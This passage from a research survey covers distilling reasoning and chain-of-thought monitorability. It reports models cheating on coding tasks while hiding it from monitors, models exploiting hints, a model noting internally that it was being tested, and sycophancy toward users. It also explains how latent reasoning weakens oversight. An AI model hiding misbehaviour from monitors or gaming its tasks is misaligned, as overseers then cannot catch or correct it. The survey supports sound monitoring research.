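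*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for deeper networks. Training removes half the remaining steps at each stage, so a problem with 16 hidden positions takes four stages instead of fifteen. The design fixes in advance which layer handles each part of the calculation. This makes the proof possible but gives the network more help than an ordinary language model has.

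Even a network that answers multi-step problems correctly may be using a shortcut. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained from scratch to answer chains of additions and subtractions directly. When the equations always appeared in the order needed to solve them, the model correctly answered every problem of up to five steps and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, which were longer than any in training. When the equations were shuffled in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to around 40%.

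Errors were more common when a variable was subtracted. Given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, a model can find c by combining the numbers as they appear, which gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. This fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the signs of 6 and 2 have to change. On five-step problems with the equations in solving order, the model trained on shuffled equations scored 92% when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was and 4% when two were.

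Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in large models from 2024. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as subtracted variables rose from none to two. It scored higher than that on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of how hard a problem is to answer directly. Word problems also present facts in varying orders, and a student trained on GSM8K answers could learn similar shortcuts.

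Capacity may still matter for longer calculations. Huang and colleagues cite theorists, including Zhiyuan Li and others in a 2024 paper, who argue that writing out steps lets a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems it otherwise couldn't.

### Training the first token of an answer

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) gives newer evidence on which kinds of reasoning a model can learn to skip. It uses questions with a fixed list of options. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is (", and the decision comes from the probability that the model assigns to each option's label as the next token. This takes one pass through the network, and the model writes no text.

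To train that decision, they have the same model reason about each question twice and record its option probabilities at the end of each chain. They then train the model to give the average of the two sets at its first answer token, without reasoning first. If one chain ends with 90% on option A and the other with 60%, the target for A is 75%.

Yu and colleagues would have trained on a single final answer, so their student had no direct information about how uncertain the teacher was. Duan and colleagues don't filter by agreement, because disagreement between the chains makes the target less certain. But their method works only when someone can list the possible answers in advance.

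Qwen3.8-27B was trained with this method on 39,279 questions. On a benchmark of about 10,900 questions, the trained model scored 79.2%, compared with 79.5% for the original model with reasoning and 73.8% without it. The trained model's answers were read from its first token, while the original model had to write its answers out, so part of the gain over 73.8% may come from that difference. On newly written questions, where both models' answers were read from the first token, training added about seven points.

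The gains were largest on tasks such as recognizing what a user wants, judging whether a request is harmful and classifying emotions. The trained model recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on four benchmarks of this kind, but a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult academic questions. Duan and colleagues explain that reasoning on the first group mostly consists of weighing the evidence for each option, while the academic questions often require intermediate results that the model doesn't reproduce in a single pass.

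This resembles the results of the 2024 experiments, where procedures that clarified a question distilled well but a procedure that calculated an answer didn't. Bad labels are a less likely explanation here, because reasoning made the teacher considerably more accurate on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The teacher was the limit on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where reasoning gave the model little improvement to pass on and training lowered its accuracy.

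More data might still help with the harder questions. Adding questions beyond the 39,279 brought little improvement, but Duan and colleagues say this is because the model wrote mostly questions that were easy for it and couldn't reliably check the answers to harder ones.

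## What the evidence implies for visible reasoning

Written reasoning helps a model calculate and lets people see how it reached its answer. System 2 distillation can keep the better answers while removing the reasoning people could inspect. When the 2024 judge used Branch-Solve-Merge to compare the two replies about watery coffee, anyone who disagreed with the verdict could object to the score for a particular criterion. The distilled judge agrees with people more often, but it writes about four tokens, which name the winner without giving any criteria.

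Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of tokens generated. They didn't test whether people could catch the distilled model's mistakes, so any conclusion about oversight is an inference from their results and from later work.

### When a model has to write its steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. This can work because models that exploit flaws in their training often first write something like "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

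Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's visible reasoning might be revealing. The stronger one is that some tasks are too hard to do without it. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces a token. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. If the worst harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, require planning of this kind, the plan should leave a readable trace. Korbak and colleagues think many severe risks probably do require such planning, but they call this an open question.

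Habit is the weaker reason to expect visible reasoning. Models often write out reasoning they don't need, and a monitor can use it, but harmless-looking text is then poor evidence of safety because the model could have done the harmful reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues also warn about latent reasoning, in which a model holds its intermediate steps as vectors and might not need to write any of them down.

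The distillation results fit this distinction fairly well. Llama 2 could learn to do without the text of Rephrase and Respond, System 2 Attention and Branch-Solve-Merge, so a monitor reading that text would have been relying on the model's habit of writing it. Distillation failed on chain-of-thought mathematics, where the text held partial results. But one method's failure doesn't prove that the text is necessary. Gradually removing the steps recovered some of the lost accuracy on the same kind of problem, and another method might recover more.

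Some misbehaviour also needs very little calculation. A model can favour longer replies when judging, or give in to a user's mistaken opinion, without any intermediate steps. Distillation worked on these kinds of task, so such misbehaviour is the least likely to leave a trace in visible reasoning.

Models can do more without writing out their reasoning than they could in 2024. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's models reason better without written steps when the base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) makes the same argument and cites a press report that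 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. If the report is correct, the model can carry out more dependent steps per token, and the architectural argument for visible reasoning applies only to longer calculations.

Anthropic has seen a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested unreleased models and reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

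In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results with each model. OpenAI did so for Astra. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 request.

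### Detecting reliance on a hint

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests how much harder it is to monitor a model that stops writing its steps. It compares four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. One answers directly and one writes its steps first. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reason latently by producing six vectors in turn and feeding each one back in as the next input.

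Like System 2 distillation, CODI uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps, and training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector.

On GSM8K, the direct model answered 25.5% of questions correctly, and the model with written steps answered 61.9%. CODI and SIM-CoT scored 55.5% and 56.1%. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, the direct model did best with 68.3%, followed by CODI with 66.4%, SIM-CoT with 64.4% and written steps with 62.9%. Written steps again helped with calculation but not with a task that needs little of it.

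The researchers then added a hint to each question that gave the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the version with the hint, so it had to distinguish a model that needed the hint from one that would have answered correctly anyway. Because the original models differed greatly in how much they used hints, Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all four to exploit them. The fine-tuning barely changed the models' accuracy when there was no hint.

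The table compares two kinds of monitor. The text reader is a language model fine-tuned to read the question and whatever the monitored model wrote. The activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal vectors at the answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In each pair, the first score is for questions from the same source as the training data, and the second is for questions from a different source (SVAMP for mathematics, SIQA for common sense). The first scores are calculated from the second scores and the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.01.

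| Model | Mathematics: text reader | Mathematics: probe | Common sense: text reader | Common sense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

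Written steps helped the text reader in mathematics because they often contradicted the answer. In one example, the steps ended at 80 but the model answered 60. The answer differed from the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. The reader could use this mismatch to detect reliance on the hint, even if the model never mentioned it.

Common-sense reasoning rarely revealed the model's reliance on a hint in this way, since a model can usually write something plausible in support of any option. The reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others. Forcing a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from a different question raised the text reader's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

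The probe did best in most comparisons, including on the direct model, which writes no reasoning. However, the text reader also scored 0.87 on the direct model's mathematics, where it saw only the question and the answer. The reader had probably learned which questions were too hard for the model, so that a correct answer to one of them suggested a hint. The probe may use the same clue, in which case its high score doesn't mean it found a trace of the model copying the hint.

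Ferreira and colleagues also tried translating the latent vectors into words. One technique, the logit lens, lists the tokens the model would be most likely to output from each vector. In mathematics this often produced numbers from the calculation, and a text reader trained on these translations scored about 0.89 for both latent models, close to the score for written steps. But on SVAMP the translations raised the reader's score by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the answer alone. On common-sense questions they were mostly unreadable. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was trained to translate the vectors, didn't improve detection on either task.

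Monitoring worked well on new mathematics questions but not on new common-sense ones, especially for the latent models. SIM-CoT's probe fell to 0.53, which is close to guessing, while the direct model's probe held up best, at 0.88. Of the four models, the direct model is the most like a student of System 2 distillation, so this is some evidence that a developer could still detect a known fault in such a student by running a probe, which a user who sees only the answer can't do.

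These results come from one small model and one kind of hint, and the researchers had trained the models to rely on that hint. The trained monitors learned from labelled examples, which the researchers obtained by running each question with and without the hint. A developer looking for misbehaviour nobody has thought of would have no such labels. The models also had no incentive to hide what they were doing.

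### Making reasoning readable again

A developer who wants shorter reasoning may not have to give up monitoring it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train a model so that its reasoning is more informative about its output. They sample several chains of thought z₁ to z_n for the same prompt x, each followed by an output o. The reward for chain i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))]

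where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when the model's output is much more probable after its own chain than after the other chains on average. A chain that would suit any output earns nothing. A second term penalizes changes in which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage the model from inventing a private code. The method uses no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour.

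Anwar and colleagues first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning. On difficult science questions, this lowered another model's rating of the reasoning's completeness and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, which was not in the training data, it recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. The original loss on the science questions was only 0.3 points, so these results are evidence about mild compression.

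A harder test used a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. The model initially cheated on 86.3% of tasks, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. After training, the model cheated on 26.6% of tasks. The monitor then caught 37.4% of the cheating, still less than half, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions.

This kind of training needs a chain of thought, and a model distilled from a System 2 method doesn't write one. A developer could keep the slow procedure and run it on disputed answers, but the distilled judge may have reached its verdict for reasons other than the criteria Branch-Solve-Merge would list.

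The alternative is to read the model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a description that contains more information about the vector. Anthropic used this method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model represented internally that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

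The training rewards accurate reconstruction, but this doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that concern about written reasoning becoming less revealing makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly.

### Models with a direct mode and a reasoning mode

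Many developers have kept visible reasoning as an option. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 can answer with or without it, so a user can pay for the extra tokens only when they seem worthwhile. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta, including Weston and Kulikov from the 2024 paper, studied how to train such a model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which is ordinary distillation from a separate teacher. The table gives results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

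| Training data | Told to answer directly: accuracy (tokens) | Told to think: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 34.0% (321) | not run |
| Reasoning and answers | 36.3% (5,134) | 37.6% (8,741) |
| Reasoning for hard questions only | 34.5% (799) | 38.9% (7,562) |

Training on final answers alone lowered the score by 3.6 points compared with full reasoning and made replies 27 times shorter. Instructing the resulting model to think carefully did not improve its score; it wrote 541 tokens and scored 32.4%. Removing the reasoning from the training data can therefore leave a model unable to reason at length on request, so users may not be able to turn the reasoning back on to check an answer.

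The mixed model learned to answer both with and without full reasoning. Li and colleagues trained it on full reasoning only for questions where DeepSeek-R1 and a non-reasoning model disagreed, about 36% of the examples. It scored 1.3 points higher than the model trained on full reasoning. That difference could be due to chance, but the mixed model did at least as well with less reasoning in its training data.

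A "non-thinking" reply can still contain worked steps, and a monitor can read those too. The model trained on full reasoning wrote over 5,000 tokens on average when told to answer directly, and even 321 tokens leave room for a short derivation. The length of the whole reply is therefore better evidence of whether a model has internalized its reasoning than the name of the mode.

Training can also move reasoning habits into the direct mode, where thinking is switched off. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined a method in which Qwen3 solves a mathematics problem in direct mode. A copy with thinking switched on, which has also seen a reference solution, supplies target probabilities for each token. The reference solution barely changed those targets. Most of the benefit came from making the direct mode behave more like the thinking mode,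 whereas System 2 distillation tries to keep the answers and drop the steps.

The company Deep Cogito claims to have gone further. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four open-weight hybrid models with 70 billion to 671 billion parameters. The company said it had trained the first three mainly to improve their direct mode, by distilling reasoning into their parameters so that a model could "directly guess the results of running reasoning". It also said the largest model matched DeepSeek V3-0324 when answering directly and, with reasoning on, matched the then-latest version of DeepSeek-R1 using chains 60% shorter.

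Deep Cogito's 2025 post doesn't describe the training in enough detail for others to repeat it. For a later version from October 2025, the European Open Source AI Index found no peer-reviewed paper, and no training code in the company's public repository. A footnote to the post says that distilling without the chains of thought "is not useful, as can be expected". This claim fits the GSM8K result, but not the tasks on which Yu and colleagues succeeded by training on answers alone.
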